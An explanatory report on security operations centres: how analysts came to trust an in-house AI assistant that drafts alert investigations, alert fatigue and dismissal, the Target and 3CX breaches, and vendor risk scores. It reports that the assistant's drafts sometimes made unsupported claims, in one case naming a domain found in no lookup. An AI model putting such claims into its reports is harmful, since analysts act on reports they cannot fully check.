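Banstola and colleagues tested directly what it takes for analysts to accept lookups done by an AI assistant, which they built for the university's SOC. Their fieldwork lasted about 14 months and used participant observation, in which researchers learn a job by doing it. Two doctoral students trained as first-tier analysts and worked regular shifts. Most of their colleagues were also students, who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers noticed that analysts spent most of their time on a ticket gathering information and little judging it, so they designed the assistant to do the gathering.

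An analyst gives the assistant a ticket number. A language model then runs lookups one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. The model runs on a computer inside the SOC and can only read information, so it cannot close a ticket or disable an account. The interface shows every reasoning step, query and raw result.

Only analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced had access to the assistant, and using it was optional. The researchers studied the 108 tickets that six analysts ran through it between April 29 and July 31, 2026, 100 of which came from just three of the analysts. For each ticket, software scored the similarity between the assistant's draft and the report the analyst filed from 0 to 100 percent, ignoring word order. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch still scored about 50 percent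 because it mentioned the same addresses and machines.

At first the assistant reported its lookup results only as text. The text was correct, but the analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Their distrust was reasonable, because a language model can write "VirusTotal flagged this address" without having checked, and an analyst could not tell from the text. From May 28, the software also opened the web page behind each lookup and attached a screenshot to the draft. The model could produce only text, so an analyst could be confident that the screenshot came from the source.

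Median reuse was 50.0 percent before the change and 96.7 percent after it, but only three tickets came before the change and 105 came after, and the researchers caution that the comparison is only descriptive. The early count is low because analysts hardly used the assistant in the four weeks they had it before the change. In the last four weeks the researchers tracked, analysts ran 48 percent of the SOC's tickets through it. They kept at least some of the screenshots on 95 of the 105 later tickets.

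The screenshots probably don't explain the whole increase. Analysts could also rewrite the assistant's standing instructions to suit their own routine and report layout. Median reuse was 98.2 percent on the 55 tickets with rewritten instructions, but only 69.8 percent on the 38 that ran under the original ones, even though at least 35 of those 38 had screenshots. Visible evidence may have persuaded analysts to try the assistant, and a familiar layout may have made them more likely to keep its text. The analysts who wrote their own instructions may also have been the most enthusiastic users, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference either.

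A screenshot shows where a result came from, but the result can still be wrong. If VirusTotal's vendors are mistaken about an address, the screenshot shows their mistake. Screenshots also did not prevent every unsupported claim in a draft. In one draft, the assistant named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the domain had come from.

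Reusing a draft also didn't mean agreeing with it. The researchers counted three levels of adoption.

| What the analyst kept | Tickets out of 108 | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Some or all of the draft's text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict | 72 | 67% |
| The recommended action | 74 | 69% |

On the other 34 tickets, analysts removed the recommended action and filed a report recommending none. They still kept most of the rest of the draft, with a median reuse of 94.2 percent. The 69 percent also overstates how often analysts accepted the assistant's advice, because it includes 38 drafts with a benign verdict, which proposed no action to reject. The other 70 drafts recommended an action, and analysts kept it in 36 of them, or about half. They accepted the assistant's evidence far more readily than its recommendations, sometimes because they knew things about the campus network that it could not look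 up.

This study is good evidence that analysts will use an AI tool's work when they can verify it quickly. It doesn't show that they would accept a vendor's secret model, because the researchers built this assistant in-house, around the SOC's own procedures, and it showed its steps. A vendor could attach similar screenshots to a score of 91, which would help the analyst check the event but wouldn't explain the score. The study also measured what analysts reused, which may differ from what they checked.

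### The time budget

*SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation, describes a SOC that receives thousands of raw alerts a day and has to investigate hundreds by hand after filtering. Its analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At 15 minutes each, 200 alerts would take 50 analyst-hours, more than a full day's work for six people. Many alerts are simpler, as the four-action investigations show, so 50 hours is a high estimate for a typical mix.

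A tool that investigates alerts saves time only if reading its output and checking it takes less time than doing the work by hand. The SOC also has to allow for drafts that analysts throw away. Let *m* be the time an alert takes by hand, *r* the time to read the draft, *c* the time to check it, and *p* the share of drafts that the analyst discards and redoes. The tool saves time if

*r* + *c* + *pm* < *m*.

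Suppose an alert takes 15 minutes to handle by hand. With the tool, reading the draft takes 2 minutes, checking it takes 5, and analysts redo one draft in ten by hand. The average is 8.5 minutes per alert, so 200 alerts take about 28 hours instead of 50. But if analysts have to repeat the lookups and checking takes 12 minutes, the average rises to 15.5 minutes, which is slower than working by hand. This is why the analyst who queried every source again got so little from the university's assistant.

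A bare score takes a second to read but leaves nearly all of the checking to the analyst, so it saves almost no time on an alert that somebody investigates properly. It can still save time by ranking the alerts, or if analysts trust it enough to skip investigating some of them.

The university's three heaviest users took a median of 9.9, 7.6 and 20.6 minutes per ticket with the assistant. Before they had it, the first estimated that a ticket took 10 to 20 minutes by hand, and the second estimated about 15 for a usual ticket. The third estimated 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one, so it is unclear whether the assistant made that analyst faster. All three said it saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30 to 50 percent. The true saving could be larger, because the recorded times included breaks and time spent on other alerts. It could also be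 smaller, because the manual times were estimates and the analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant.

### Can an explanation replace the lookups?

Two small trials in working SOCs give little support to the idea that analysts would need to check verdicts less if they could see the reasoning behind them.

Eriksson and Grov (2022), in *Towards XAI in the SOC*, interviewed ten people who worked in or supported one SOC. They showed each person two alerts for a reconnaissance scan, in which an attacker probes a machine to find out what it is running. One alert came from a signature that fired when an address sent more than 50 connection requests in a second. The other came from a neural network, and the researchers presented it first without an explanation and then with explanations from two common methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME runs the model on many slightly altered copies of an event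 and fits a simpler model to the resulting scores. SHAP estimates how much each measurement contributed to the score by replacing measurements with other plausible values. Each explanation showed the three most influential measurements.

Participants found some of this useful. One said the methods showed "values (features) I never would have thought of checking" and sped up the work by suggesting where to start. But as a group, they didn't think the explanations shortened analysis for either kind of alert or gave them enough to make a decision. This is understandable, because the SHAP table listed technical details of the network traffic, such as a "time to live" value of 254. An analyst would still have to find out whose machine was scanning and whether somebody had approved it.

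The analysts also asked for more information about the model, including its past performance, and for earlier analyses of the same type of alert. Explanations may therefore give analysts more to read before they can decide. The researchers collected opinions about one prepared example and did not time anyone, so their trial cannot show whether explanations speed up real work.

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States studied how a team of 11 analysts at a large company used explanations in live work. A model classified PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious or benign, and analysts decided whether to pass each alert on for deeper investigation. A new tool used a version of SHAP to show which features of a file had counted for and against the verdict. Software logged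 the analysts' decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and whether they opened it.

The analysts made little use of the explanations, and their decisions became no more accurate. The researchers judged the tool a failure for this task, although another group of security staff showed interest in it. Part of the problem may have been that the model's verdict appeared in the analysts' triage system, while the explanation was in a separate file-scanning application. It is therefore unclear from the pilot whether the explanations were unhelpful or just inconvenient to open. The alerts were also unusually difficult, because other tools had already dealt with the obvious malware and often disagreed about what remained. The researchers surveyed the analysts about how much they trusted the tool but learned little, because the analysts were too busy with alerts.

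## When are unexplained alerts dismissed, and at what cost?

Analysts are most likely to dismiss an alert when similar alerts have turned out to be harmless and the team has more alerts than it can investigate. If the alert also gives no reason, it takes longer to check, and analysts are more tempted to dismiss it. This account fits what analysts say, but the main controlled experiment on false alarms hardly tests it, because the participants worked for less than an hour and had no growing queue of alerts. Most of what is known about the harm comes from a few attacks in which somebody dismissed a correct alert.

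### Why repeated false alarms lead to dismissal

In the invented SOC from earlier, 8 of the day's 200 alerts pointed to real attacks. At 15 minutes an alert, the team would find one attack for every 6.25 hours of work. If the tools raised 800 alerts for the same 8 attacks, each attack would take 25 hours to find. The tools would miss no more attacks than before, but each alert would be worth less of an analyst's time.

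*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) cites measurements from a SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent corresponded to true attacks, and 49 percent were benign triggers. Even at one minute per alert, a team would need about 167 hours, on average, to find each alert that corresponded to a true attack.

Now suppose the invented SOC can investigate only 160 of its 200 daily alerts. After five days, a full day's worth of alerts is waiting. An analyst might skip the ones with low scores, or select forty with the same title and close them all with one comment. Ndichu and colleagues list skimming by severity among the ways analysts cope with the volume, along with blanket suppression rules and over-reliance on severity scores. An analyst who skims doubts that most alerts matter but trusts the tool to rank them. Alahmadi and colleagues point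 out that some SOCs also judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which rewards quick closure.

Habituation differs from deliberate triage: a person's response to a signal weakens because the signal keeps repeating. An analyst who decides that a type of alert deserves only two minutes can still notice when one looks odd, but a habituated analyst may see the familiar title and miss the unfamiliar address below it. Opacity probably makes this worse, because a real attack looks just like a false alarm if every alert shows only a score and a generic title. Alahmadi and colleagues argue that the tedium of checking alarms causes "alarm burnout" and eventually desensitization, but they relied on interviews and did not measure how analysts' attention changed over time.

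### Has anyone investigated?

An analyst's decision to close an alert is a considered one if they looked at something that could have changed it, however long they spent. Kersten's interns, for example, were right to close some alerts as soon as they saw a "404" error.

*False positive EDR System Alert*, an undated thread on the support forum of the business phone software company 3CX, shows staff dismissing an alert on much less evidence. ESET's security software had flagged 3CX's desktop app on a customer's computer. Staff asked which version the customer had, but a public holiday delayed the answer. They then marked the alert as a false positive because they had received no update and no similar reports, and suggested asking ESET why it had flagged the app. The lack of similar reports is weak evidence that the app was safe, and the lack of an update is not evidence of that.

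Ndichu and colleagues separate the two problems by defining an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody has made a decision. In the invented SOC, it is 40 in 200, or 20 percent. But if an analyst closes those 40 in bulk as "benign positive" without looking at them, every alert will have a recorded decision and the measured rate will fall to zero.

### Dismissing alerts in advance

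An exclusion is a standing exception written into a detection rule, so it dismisses alerts before anyone can look at them.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran tracked exclusions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of Sigma rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. The researchers estimate that 86.7 percent of exclusions remain in force after three years. These counts are approximate because the researchers used software to identify exclusions, and a manual check suggested that about one in six of its detections was wrong.

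Adding an exclusion takes very little work. In November 2021, a maintainer added one line to a rule that detects programs reading the Windows memory that holds login secrets. The line exempted taskhostw.exe, an ordinary Windows program that had been causing false positives. To remove such a line safely, somebody has to find out why it was added and whether the reason still applies, and this is rarely anyone's job. When a rule was the collection's only coverage of an attack technique, its exclusions lasted about as long as those on other rules, so maintainers don't seem to have reviewed the riskiest exclusions first.

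The taskhostw.exe exclusion is fairly safe because it specifies the file's full path in a protected Windows folder, where an attacker would need special privileges to put a program. But an attacker without such privileges could satisfy 64.1 percent of the path-based exclusions just by choosing the right filename. A public project maintains these written rules, so the figures may not describe a SOC's private exclusions, and they don't cover learned models.

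### What happens to people's judgment when most alarms are false?

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) compared two groups who triaged similar alerts with different shares of false alarms. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington through email lists for computing students, two security courses and the university's IT security office. Most were probably students rather than working analysts, although the researchers argue that many front-line analysts are beginners too.

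In *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) used alerts, based on real university alerts, reporting that a user had logged in from two cities too quickly to have traveled between them. In one true alarm, an account logged in from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both times through ordinary internet providers. In one false alarm, the cities were Miami and London, but the Miami login came through a mobile network, and a traveler's phone may still connect through its home country. Participants could read each alert's details and consult a guide with typical travel times, so these verdicts were not opaque.

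Participants decided whether to escalate each of 50 alerts. For one group, 25 were true and 25 false (a 50 percent false-alarm rate). For the other, 7 were true and 43 false (86 percent). The researchers assigned people to the groups at random and told them neither the rate nor whether their answers were right. They discarded the answers of one person who failed an attention check.

| Result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
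|---|---:|---:|
| True alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| True alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct, median | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 min | 18.8 min |

The groups did not differ significantly in how many true alarms they escalated. But the second group had only seven true alarms, so each miss lowered a person's score by 14 percentage points. The experiment could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

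The share of escalations that were correct fell from 80 to 33 percent mostly because of the mix of alerts. The groups' averages imply that people in the first group escalated about 28 percent of the false alarms they saw, and people in the second about 23 percent, so there is no sign that the second group was worse at recognizing a false alarm. Its members saw many more false alarms, however, and made about 10 mistaken escalations each, compared with 7 in the first group. They also made only about 5 correct ones. The abstract of *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019) gives somewhat different figures for the experiment but also reports that the false-alarm rate didn't appear to affect analysts' ability to recognize false alarms.

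The second group also took 40 percent longer. Layman and Roden suggest that people check more when they can't rely on a system, or that this group saw too few true alarms to learn what one looks like. False alarms may also take longer to judge.

These results don't look like dismissal. One participant in the 86 percent group reported escalating many more alerts than seemed justified "so that a threat would not go unnoticed." The participant faced no consequences for this, whereas in a SOC the second-tier analysts would soon complain. The experiment suggests that a high false-alarm rate doesn't immediately make people ignore alarms when they have time to read them, but it can't show how people would respond after six months of the same alert.

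Layman and Roden summarize earlier experiments on how the rarity of threats affects people's ability to detect them. Sawyer and Hancock found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer. The effect appeared when 99 percent of the emails were harmless. Dutt and colleagues trained people on simulated alarms, of which either 52 or 12 percent were threats, then tested everyone on a set with 32 percent. Those who had trained with more threats caught more of them and raised fewer false alarms. A new analyst who sees almost nothing but false alarms may therefore miss an attack through lack of practice, even if they don't distrust the tool.

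Experiments with other kinds of alarm found that people who were told an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time responded to roughly that share of its warnings. When people had no way to check whether an alarm was right, they tended to obey every alarm or ignore them all. The second finding is the best experimental reason to expect opacity to increase dismissal. It applies less to an analyst who can search the logs, but it may well apply to one who doesn't have time to search them.

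### Target, 2013

Thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target in late 2013, after its security staff had received correct alerts. Much of what is publicly known about those alerts comes from *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2014), which draws on interviews with more than ten former employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives a more detailed timeline, but committee staff compiled it from press reports and published expert analyses, so it does not independently confirm the magazine's account.

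| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| Around November 28 | Target's Symantec antivirus software detects suspicious behavior involving one of its servers |
| November 30 | Attackers install software to carry card data out of the network, and FireEye, a newly bought detection tool, raises alerts about the same server |
| December 2 | Card data starts leaving the network |
| Around midnight, December 2–3 | Attackers update their software twice, setting off more FireEye alerts |
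| December 12 | The US Justice Department warns Target |
| December 15 | Target confirms the theft and removes the malware |

Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed the November 30 alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did not stop the attack. The team had switched off FireEye's option to delete malware automatically, so someone had to act to remove it.

FireEye labeled the alert "malware.binary", a generic name for unfamiliar malware, and gave it the highest severity on its scale. Details soon followed, including the addresses of the servers that would receive the stolen data. This account comes from one unnamed person who had consulted on Target's investigation. If this account is right, the label explained very little, but the analysts could have asked why a Target server would contact those addresses, or noticed that Symantec's warnings pointed to the same machine.

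It is uncertain whether anyone at Target dismissed the alerts. Bloomberg Businessweek says that "nothing happened" in Minneapolis, but a Target spokeswoman said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act* that the team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. If that is right, the team did dismiss the alerts, after considering them, and its decision turned out to be wrong.

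Several things may have contributed to Target's failure to act on the FireEye alerts, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each mattered. The usual explanation is too many false alarms. Two outside experts told reporters that security staff don't usually get excited about FireEye's generic alerts, which come with little information, and their informed guess was that Target received hundreds a day. Bloomberg Businessweek's sources thought the team might still have been skeptical of the tool, which it had finished testing only in May. The SOC's manager had also left in October. FireEye worked by running incoming files on virtual computers and watching what they did, so the case is about a poorly explained alert and doesn't show how people treat a learned model.

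Target spent $61 million responding to the breach by February 1, 2014, and its profit for the holiday quarter fell by 46 percent. The first alerts gave the security team about two days before any card data left the network. Bloomberg Businessweek claims that the theft would never have happened if the team had responded properly, which is too confident because the attackers might have found another way to get the data out.

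A DataBreaches.net post, *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014), compares the Target breach with one at the department store chain Neiman Marcus. The intruders there reportedly set off almost 60,000 alarms that staff took for false positives. If so, the alarms looked like noise because the attack kept setting them off.

### 3CX, 2023

On March 22, 2023, a 3CX customer posted on the company's forum that SentinelOne, an EDR product, had raised threat alerts about an update to the 3CX desktop app. The customer asked whether other security products were flagging it too, according to Ars Technica's *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*. Attackers had in fact put malicious code into the update, but it came from 3CX itself and carried the company's digital signature, which normally indicates that software is genuine.

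The customer's post included some of SentinelOne's reasons. Kowatek's repost of the article mentions signs of shellcode (a small piece of code that attackers often use to take control of a program) and of code injected into another program's memory. Readers of the thread therefore had more than a score, but they would have needed some expertise to judge whether a legitimate update could behave that way. Doncaster Chamber's *IMPORTANT SECURITY ALERT* describes the detections as behavioral, meaning they were based on what the program did. Either written rules or a learned model could produce such detections.

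One customer downloaded the 3CX app again and got the same alert. This ruled out a damaged download, but not a compromised source, which both copies shared. Watching the program for a day or two might not have exposed the attack either. Huntress' *3CX VoIP software compromise supply chain threats* explains that one part of the malware waited seven days before contacting the attackers' servers.

Some users decided that SentinelOne was mistaken and created exceptions to let the app run, according to Kowatek's repost. TechTarget reported that SentinelOne had been blocking the app automatically for about a week, so an exception removed a protection that was already working. The forum's moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne and told customers to contact it. According to a post quoted in Help Net Security's *3CX customers targeted via trojanized desktop app* (2023), products from CrowdStrike,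 ESET and Palo Alto Networks had also flagged the app, and 3CX had said they were wrong.

CrowdStrike published its findings on March 29. It matched the malware's communications and encryption key to an earlier campaign that it had attributed to a North Korean group. 3CX then acknowledged that the problem seemed to lie in a software library bundled with its app.

Customers and support staff dismissed these alerts, and it isn't clear how many of them worked in a SOC. Their mistake was understandable at first, when only one product was flagging signed software from a known supplier. It became harder to defend as more reports came in. The harm from their exceptions is hard to estimate, because an exception did serious harm only if the malware ran to completion on that computer. Elastic found that the program the malware eventually downloaded appeared to steal information.

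### Dismissals that leave no news story

The AI Incident Database's *FireEye* page lists the Target alerts as an incident, but no database lists the harmless alerts that Target's staff rightly closed the same week. Suppose 1,000 security operations centers each dismiss 50 alerts a day, or about 18 million a year in total. If one dismissal in a million leads to a publicized breach, about 18 will make the news each year and nobody will hear about the rest. Someone who reads only those stories will think dismissal is far more dangerous than it usually is. Hindsight adds to this misperception, because investigators already know which alert mattered.

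The stories can also make dismissal look safer than it is, because a correct alert that an analyst dismisses leaves no story if nobody discovers the intrusion or traces it back to the alert.

A SOC could measure how often it wrongly dismisses alerts by fully investigating a random sample of those it had dismissed. This takes a lot of work when attacks are rare. If a team spent 75 hours checking 300 dismissed alerts, at 15 minutes each, and found no attack, it could be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 1 in 100 of its dismissals were mistakes. A team that dismissed 40 alerts a day could therefore still be missing an attack every two or three days.

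## When does local knowledge justify overriding a detection model?

Local knowledge justifies an override when it explains the specific event in the alert and the analyst has reason to think it is still true. For example, if a server sends its backups to the same address at 2 a.m. every night, an analyst has good reason to close an alert about a large transfer from that server to that address at that hour. "We get a lot of these" is a much weaker reason, because it would be just as true if one of them were an attack. Analysts rely on both kinds of reason, and they keep most of what they know in their heads.

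### What analysts know about their own networks

In *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009) studied people who watched their own organizations' networks for attacks. They interviewed 11 people individually and two groups of six, followed a mailing list for a year and surveyed 54 analysts. Most interviewees were network or system administrators who did security work alongside other duties. The analysts' tools matched signatures, so the study is evidence about what analysts know but not about how they treat a learned model.

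All the participants stressed the importance of knowing their own network. One kept a small window of alerts open all day and took more than a few a minute as a sign of trouble, although he knew that 200 a minute would be normal elsewhere. *Developing expertise for network intrusion detection* (2009), by the same researchers, distinguishes domain expertise, which covers networking and security in general, from situated expertise, which concerns one environment and has to change as that environment does.

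Training on data from thousands of a vendor's customers can give a model something like domain expertise. A model that builds a baseline of normal behavior also gains a little situated expertise, since it can learn that a server is busy every night. But it can't learn why the server is busy, or that the network team will replace a firewall on Tuesday, unless someone makes that information available to it.

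The SOC staff interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues wanted to know what each device was for, where it was and who owned it, and they also needed to know about the customer's business. One participant described investigating heavy outgoing traffic from a customer to another company, then discovering that the customer had recently bought that company. Another looked up where customers were and what hours they worked, because the team had once been surprised by a network that went quiet on a Friday.

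Goodall and colleagues combined events from their interviews into a workday for a fictional analyst, Marcus. He begins by discarding two alerts, one for a web server attack on a machine with no web server and one for a Windows attack on a Linux machine. If he is right about the machines, neither attack could have worked, and he doesn't need to find out who sent them.

In the afternoon, Marcus's knowledge of the company makes him more worried about an alert. It shows an overseas computer contacting one of the company's file servers, and he knows the company has no overseas clients and the server's address isn't public. He looks up the vulnerability, asks the server's administrator whether a recent patch fixed it, and lowers the severity of future alerts of this type only after hearing that it did.

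### Tunnels, backups and a drop table

In the South Florida study, analysts tried an AI assistant built for their university's SOC, and Banstola and colleagues compared its draft verdicts with the ones the analysts filed. The table shows all 108 tickets, and some cells are calculated from the researchers' other counts.

| Assistant's draft verdict | Analyst filed benign | Analyst filed uncertain | Analyst filed malicious | Total |
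|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Analysts changed the verdict on 36 tickets, 34 of them toward benign. This could be because most alerts are harmless and the assistant is cautious, or because analysts were too ready to close tickets. The researchers had no independent record of which events were attacks, so the table isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

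Fifteen of the 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign came from one signature, which fires when a computer connects to a web address in the default format of Cloudflare's tunnel service. A tunnel makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet. A student can use one to show a project to a friend, but an attacker could also use one to get back into a machine. The assistant had no information about how common tunnels were on this network. The analysts knew that students ran their own devices there and that it was not unusual for a student to set up a tunnel.

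Banstola and colleagues conclude that the assistant lacked a base rate but had not reasoned badly. That is a fair explanation of why the analysts disagreed with it, but what they knew may not have been enough to close every ticket. That students often run tunnels is true of the network as a whole, and it would not be reassuring if the connection came from a payroll server. The analyst also needs to know whose computer it was, and the university's lookup tools could not always provide that information. On 12 of the 108 tickets, the assistant's searches returned nothing and analysts filled in the device, the user or the content of the traffic by hand.

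A scheduled job can give the analyst a more specific explanation. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organizations, all with experience of language models. One manager said a model kept flagging his company's nightly backups as suspicious. They were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night, which "ticked all the boxes for an exfiltration alert" (exfiltration is copying data out of the network without authorization).

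This is one manager's recollection, but other participants had the same complaint. An analyst who had tried language models for triage found them too generic for his customers' systems. A member of a red team, which attacks its own organization to test the defenses, said that a model can't distinguish true alarms from false ones without context about the corporate environment. About half of the participants blamed unreliable output on missing context.

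The backup schedule is a better reason for an override than the fact that tunnels are common, because the analyst can use it to predict what the transfer should look like. The transfer should come from a certain server, go to a certain address, start at about the same time as last night's and be roughly as large. If tonight's transfer goes somewhere new, the schedule doesn't explain it. An analyst who closes every alert about a large overnight transfer with the comment "backups" is no longer checking transfers against the schedule, and a thief could copy out data at the same hour without anyone investigating.

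A written rule caused a similar problem for Alahmadi's furniture seller, whose orders for a "drop table" set off an alarm for a database attack. The British provider that monitored the seller could not simply turn the signature off, even though its manager thought the signature was poor. A shop that takes orders through a website is an obvious target for this attack, and a real attacker might send the same two words. The provider's knowledge of the catalog therefore justifies closing an alert when the words appear in an order for furniture. To confirm this, an analyst has to read the traffic, which is impossible if it is encrypted and the SOC cannot decrypt it.

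### Seven outright conflicts

Analysts closed seven of the university's tickets as benign after the assistant had drafted a verdict of "malicious". Local knowledge seems to have had little to do with these decisions, even though they would seem to be the best test of it against a tool's verdict.

One was a plain mistake by the assistant. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless public service that tells users their internet address. This triggered a signature because some malware uses such services to report where its victim is. The alert included, as background, a link to a VirusTotal page about one of these programs. The assistant mistook the malware on that page for something found on the computer and wrote that the traffic matched its behavior, although it noted in the same draft that no matching program had run there. An analyst could have caught this by reading the ticket carefully,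 without knowing anything about the university.

Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as cases that could have gone either way. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when the traffic matched a signature for malicious activity. In four of these, the traffic came from outside, from addresses belonging to large cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The firewall had already blocked it because its content matched signatures for the messages that malware exchanges with its operators. The assistant reported that the addresses had clean reputations but still classified the traffic as malicious. The analysts read the same information and closed the tickets as benign because nothing had got through.

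Part of this disagreement is about the word "benign". Alahmadi and colleagues do not count a failed attack as a benign trigger, because malicious activity still caused the alarm. If the blocked traffic was an attack, the assistant chose the better label, but the analysts were still right that it needed no action.

Two other tickets are clearer examples of local knowledge. The analysts accepted the assistant's verdict that the activity was malicious but deleted the action it recommended, because someone had already disabled the user's account or the network had already dropped the traffic. This kind of override requires only knowing what has happened since the alert fired.

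### How local knowledge goes wrong

Networks change without anyone telling the SOC. One of Alahmadi's interviewees described a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, the short messages that network devices use to test connections and report errors. The networking team sat next to the analysts but didn't know the cause, which turned out to be a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the SOC. In the researchers' survey, 15 of the 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with changes to the network is difficult but necessary for understanding alerts, and one disagreed.

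The flood wasted some of the SOC's effort, but out-of-date knowledge is more dangerous when it makes an alert look harmless. Marcus's most serious alert concerns an attack on the company's email server, which he helped configure. A patch for the vulnerability exists, but he finds that nobody has applied it. If he had assumed that the company patches its servers and closed the alert, he would have missed a real intrusion.

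Much of this knowledge is also in one person's memory. Goodall and colleagues found that their interviewees tracked what was normal on their networks almost entirely from memory, although several thought a database would help. This can work on a small network with a long-serving administrator. At the South Florida university, the student analysts stayed in the SOC for only one or two years, and two of the six people who used the assistant left during the study. A new analyst may see the same tunnel alert and not know that it is common.

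Analysts partly make up for this by asking each other. *I know my network*, an exploratory field study by Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi, found much more collaboration than the usual picture of analysts working alone suggests. Marcus phones the person who runs the firewall, then the network operator on duty, and later messages the file server's administrator. Each of them knows something he doesn't or can do something he can't, but he has to know whom to ask, and they have to answer.

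Managed security providers often have less local knowledge. An analyst at one told Alahmadi and colleagues that the provider could do a better job the more a customer shared. Contracts limit which logs a provider receives, and customers with classified networks may refuse to show analysts a network diagram. Even the manager who told the drop table story was only assuming that the product was a fold-down side table. An engineer at another provider said that analysts tend to report a lot of alarms to customers as a precaution. That is reasonable when only the customer can explain an event, though customers don't always know either. When one provider noticed that a server had gone quiet and asked whether anything had changed, the customer would have to check.

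An attacker who behaves like an ordinary user is harder to deal with, because the analyst's knowledge can be accurate and still lead to the wrong decision. The intruder on Marcus's email server seems to be copying data out over FTP, an old file transfer method. The firewall allows outgoing FTP because employees often need to fetch files from clients. An analyst who knew only that could have confidently overridden an alert about the transfer.

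Marcus becomes suspicious because the email server is sending data to a machine he has never seen before. His detailed knowledge of the server exposes an attack that a general fact about the company would have helped to hide. Marcus's day is a composite, so it can't show how often attackers succeed this way. But the customers who made exceptions for 3CX's compromised phone app were in a similar position. They knew they had installed the app themselves from a legitimate supplier, but that didn't protect them.

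### What written records leave out

Writing local knowledge down makes it available to the next shift, and to a model if the SOC connects it to the records. An asset list can record each machine's owner, purpose and operating system. Goodall and colleagues found that organizations rarely collected this information and that it soon went out of date as people moved or repurposed machines. Even an accurate list shows only what a machine is supposed to do. If a computer is running a web server that isn't on the list, a colleague or an intruder may have installed it yesterday.

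An analyst can learn from a change record that an administrator planned to move a database on Saturday night. If anyone had filed one, the analyst could have explained the ICMP flood in a minute. But an approved change covers only certain work by certain people, and an analyst who sees "maintenance" in the record may excuse everything else that happened that night. The override is much safer if the analyst also checks that the account and machines in the alert match those in the record, which takes a little longer.

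An exclusion records an analyst's conclusion, but not necessarily the reason for it. One of Goodall's interviewees had removed the signatures for attacks on PHP, a programming language for websites, because his organization didn't use it. If a colleague later installs software that runs on PHP, those signatures won't be there to detect attacks on it. Leaving every signature on is hardly practical, though. Another interviewee tried it with a new version of Snort, an open-source intrusion detection system, and got two and a half million alerts in a couple of hours. Participants who cut back their signatures knew that they were probably missing real attacks. If analysts recorded the reason for each exclusion and a date for checking it, their successors would at least know what conditions it depends on.

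Past tickets preserve more detail, but analysts tend to tidy them. On 26 of the 108 tickets at the university, the analyst deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. Someone who later searches for the same signature will find a firm verdict and may not learn that the assistant was uncertain. Fifteen tunnel tickets closed as benign are also not fifteen independent pieces of evidence if the analysts closed each one on the assumption that tunnels are usually harmless on this network, and nobody contacted the computer's owner.

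A chief information security officer in Thurner's study suggested that a language model could compare each new alert with past ones and recommend whatever had worked before. None of the participants reported having such a system. It could save a lot of time on alerts about nightly backups. But it could also label a sixteenth tunnel benign because analysts had closed fifteen earlier tunnel alerts without checking them, and an analyst who reviewed those tickets to check the verdict would find that they all supported it.

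## What can customers see and change in a vendor's risk score?

Customers can usually see what kinds of evidence went into a vendor's risk score, but not how much each kind counted or how often the score is wrong. They have more control over what happens after the model scores an event. For example, they can set the score at which the product blocks a file, or turn off alerts about a program they trust. The documentation for four widely sold products (Microsoft Entra ID Protection, CrowdStrike Falcon, Vectra AI and SentinelOne) follows this pattern, though vendors may tell large customers more in private.

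### Named inputs, missing numbers

Entra ID Protection looks for stolen accounts and gives users and sign-ins a low, medium or high risk level. Microsoft calculates the levels with machine learning and says they represent its confidence that somebody unauthorized knows the user's credentials. "High" means Microsoft is "highly confident" that the account is compromised, which could mean that it is right 99% of the time or 70%. In Elastic's detection rule *Entra ID High Risk Sign-in*, D'Haese (2021) notes that Microsoft gives no specific details of how it calculates risk.

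Microsoft names the inputs to individual detections. "Unfamiliar sign-in properties" compares a sign-in with the user's history, including the network address, location, device and browser. "Atypical travel" compares the time between two sign-ins with the time needed to travel between the two locations. An analyst can check these facts in the sign-in log without knowing how Microsoft weights them. The high-risk "leaked credentials" verdict is hardly opaque, because it appears only when a password found in a breach matches the user's current one.

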